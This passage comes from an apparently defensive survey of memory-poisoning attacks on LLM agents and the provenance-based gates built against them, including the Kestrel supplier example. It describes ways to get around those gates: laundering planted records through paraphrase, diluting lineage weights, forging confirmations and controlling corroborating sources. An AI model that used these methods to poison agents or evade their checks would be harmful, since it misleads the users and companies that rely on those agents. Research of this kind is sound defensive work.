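The table compares the firewall with filters that search a memory's text for suspicious words. The web-page test uses a different filter from the other three. In the local web server test, an attack counted only if it changed something on the server, for example by deleting a file.

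| Test (malicious / legitimate cases) | Attacks succeed, no defence | Attacks succeed, text filter | Legitimate actions completed, text filter | Attacks succeed, firewall | Legitimate actions completed, firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template cases, Qwen2.5-14B (30 / 12) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Local web server (20 / 5) | 100% | 30.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Recorded AgentDojo runs (629 / 97) | 100% | 51.8% | 77.3% | 0% | 100% |
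| Web pages (1,824 / 1,856) | 100% | 68.9% | 98.5% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect scores follow largely from the design of the tests, because the firewall checks for a recorded confirmation, which every legitimate action had and no attack did. The results confirm that the software works as intended and that it needs the metadata. Without reliable provenance, the same gate stopped every attack in these four tests but also every legitimate action.

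It is more informative to see what happens when the metadata is incomplete or false, or when a search misses the relevant record:

| Condition | Attacks succeed | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Source missing from 10% of records | 0% | 88.7% |
| Source missing from 20% of records | 0% | 81.4% |
| Confirmation missing from 20% of records | 0% | 78.4% |
| 20 distracting memories, search returns 10 | 0% | 79.4% |
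| 20 distracting memories, search returns 20 | 0% | 99.0% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risky actions labelled as read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

When data about a source is missing, the firewall treats that source as the least trusted kind, which blocks some legitimate work but does not reduce safety. Each false label, however, lets roughly one attack through. The platform's log and its list of risk classes therefore need as much protection as the memory itself.

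Xu, Xiao and colleagues tested single agents and say their work doesn't fully cover memory shared by several users or authority passed from one agent to another. In the Kestrel case, three agents handle the claim between the web page and the order. The fields would stay with the records as long as every agent writes through the same software, but a direct message between agents could carry the claim without them. *MAP-Graph* (2026) is designed for shared memory and also checks messages between agents that contributed to a proposed action. MAPLE-Guard restricts the sharing of suspicious records, and MemTX restricts irreversible calls while drafts await approval.

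### What the proofs cover

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, supports a similar limit with machine-checked proofs. In this scheme, TMA-NM, untrusted text may not justify any consequential action, an agent's own notes may inform an action but not justify it, and data from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action. Whatever an agent derives from untrusted text inherits the restriction. An action based on such text can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources back the value that matters, such as the payee, or the user approves that particular action. Each approval names the tool, the value and the amount, and works only once.

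The property to prove is that no record of untrusted origin causes a consequential action in any other way. Louck used TLC, a program that works through every state of a small formal model. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. TLC established three results:

- **Text and erasable links are not enough.** A gate that decides from a record's wording, or from links that rewriting can erase, fails. The attacker stores an untrusted record, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
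- **The origin must be fixed at the start.** A gate fails if the store doesn't record the origin at the moment of writing.
- **Louck's rule holds.** None of the 3,270 reachable states violates the property.

TLC also checked that no single step from any state satisfying a stronger condition can break that condition. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning works for any number of records and sessions, and leaves a fully mechanized proof to future work.

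All of this assumes that the software labels origins correctly, that the attacker cannot control the user's approvals, and that the corroborating sources are independent. The model also simplifies paraphrasing, the step that causes most of the trouble in practice, by treating it as an edit to an existing record that leaves the origin field unchanged. In a real store, the language model writes a new record, and the software has to track what the language model had read in order to pass the restriction on. The proof doesn't show that any software does this, and it doesn't cover memory shared between agents.

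Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, uses weighted links to carry distrust from one record to later ones. They prove that if every link in a chain from an untrusted record to a later one has a weight above the threshold, the later record is untrusted too. But a record with no link above the threshold is trusted by default, and Ouyang and Hou demonstrate two ways to exploit this. An agent can write a record without declaring a parent or retrieving anything first, or an attacker can surround the untrusted parent with trusted ones until its weight falls to 0.2, below a threshold of 0.3. Stricter settings stop both attacks, but refusing sensitive actions based on records without parents also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which a user had stored an instruction directly.

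Louck tested several defences on eight models. Laundered attacks succeeded in 68% of cases both with no defence and with one that scores the text, in 47% with one modelled on MemLineage, and in none with TMA-NM. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MemLineage, because Louck's version loses the link when an agent summarizes. In its simplest setting, MemLineage treats every retrieved record as a full-weight parent, so an ordinary summary would keep the link.

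A test on Mem0 shows the benefit of keeping authority outside the text. Louck's software kept the claims' origins in its own record, so Mem0 could not remove them when it rewrote the text. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without the defence and in none with it, and the agents completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way.

### When the work depends on outside information

The main objection to a gate that refuses every sensitive action with untrusted text in the prompt is that it would block much of the agents' work, because the company needs what is in the web pages and emails they read. Ouyang and Hou built 13 legitimate tasks with both trusted and untrusted material in the prompt, such as a bill from a reliable source next to a stranger's note. That kind of gate blocked all 13. MemLineage, which checks the origin of each argument separately, completed nine of them and blocked the attacker's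 values in all 13. If a note names the wrong recipient for a payment and the bill names the right one, MemLineage uses the recipient from the bill. It refuses the action when there is no trusted value to substitute.

Another reply is to gate only risky actions. *MAP-Graph* gives each record a trust score and requires 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones, so an agent may be allowed to mention a record but not act on it. In 200 test cases with low-risk or already confirmed actions, Xu, Xiao and colleagues' firewall never requested an extra confirmation. In another 50, where the necessary support was missing, it blocked the action until it received one confirmation. The researchers supplied those confirmations, so the test doesn't measure how soon people would tire of the requests and approve everything.

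The value of a confirmation depends on what the person sees. If the prompt reads only "Order 50 valves from Kestrel?", a buyer who has read the analyst's recommendation will probably agree. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that displays the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source. A buyer who saw the source could notice that the safety claim came from a web page, provided the display traced m6 back to that page.

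A language model can replace the person who approves or rejects requests at the gate, but it rejects some legitimate ones. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect with a score from 0 to 100 that combines seven abilities. Across four agents, the score ranged from 86 to 96 when every decision was correct, from 79 to 90 when the agent's own model decided, and from 50 to 80 when a small separate model with four billion parameters decided. No attack succeeded under any of these conditions, but this is weak evidence that the models can detect attacks, since at most 10% succeeded even when the gate approved every request.

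PerMIT can reuse an approval for the same value and tool, whatever the task or date. Once a buyer approves "Kestrel" for the ordering tool, later orders can go through without another approval. After retracting m1, the company would have to withdraw that approval too. Louck's single-use approvals avoid this problem but require more clicks.

Corroboration reduces the number of questions put to the user. When Louck switched off the rule that lets two trusted sources unlock an action, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The sources have to be independent, for the same reason that a second planted page must not be enough to keep a conclusion. In a test where the attacker controlled two trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. When both sources belonged to the same organization, counting them as one stopped every attack. Requiring three sources also stopped attacks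 from two independent sources, but it sends more legitimate actions to the user for confirmation.

A more basic difficulty in the Kestrel case is that Kestrel is a real supplier. The national register and the company's own supplier list might both confirm its name, and Louck's gate could then allow the order even though the reason for it is false. Most attacks in these tests instead insert a wrong value, such as the attacker's bank account, which two honest sources would not confirm. To guard against the false reason, the company would have to require corroboration for the safety audit as well as the payee.

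Jiang and colleagues also let users share the work of checking. Once enough of them have approved an entry for a tool, others may use it without asking. In a simulated community of 120 users, this saved each user 2.36 approvals on average, or 38%. The protection depends on how well reviewers recognize a bad entry. If an entry needs N approvals and the attacker controls f of the reviewers, it passes all the honest ones with a probability of at most

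(1 − q)^(N − f),

where q is the lowest probability that an honest reviewer catches it. With ten approvals and three hostile reviewers, the result is 0.8% if q is 50%, but 48% if q is 10%. (An entry that somebody disputes can also pass through a separate panel.) Reviewers may well recognize a hidden instruction half the time. A plausible statement about a valve maker's audit is much harder to catch, especially if everyone checks it against the same planted page.

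### Advice that triggers no gated action

A false claim can do harm without any risky tool call. If the analyst reports that Kestrel is safe and fast, a buyer may place the order by hand. The buyer who has to confirm a1 may also rely on that report, which would make the confirmation less independent than it looks. An agent that believes the audit might skip the inspection on delivery, and a gate can't stop an omission because there is no call to block. Louck found that untrusted memories still biased answers under every defence, including TMA-NM, which doesn't try to block them. Xu, Xiao and colleagues add that several low-risk actions can together cause serious harm.

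PerMIT goes further. Much as FIDES does with tool results, it shows the planning agent only a reference to untrusted text in memory until someone has approved the content at the gate. Jiang and colleagues proved the effect of this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting conditions, user inputs and randomness, and let their untrusted memories differ in any way. Then

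DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂),

where DT is everything the gate displayed and the decisions made there, and Beh is everything the agent did and replied. The proof assumes that the software labels sources correctly, displays content faithfully and never alters stored text. As long as m1 stays hidden, it can't influence the analyst's advice except through what the gate displays.

But the analyst can't use m1 either, and the company wanted information about suppliers. Once somebody approves the audit claim, the agent may rely on it, but Jiang and colleagues point out that "trusted" describes a claim's origin and authorization, not its truth. Louck would instead let the agent use the claim in an answer and show where it came from. A buyer who reads that the audit claim comes from an unverified web page can call the auditor before ordering.
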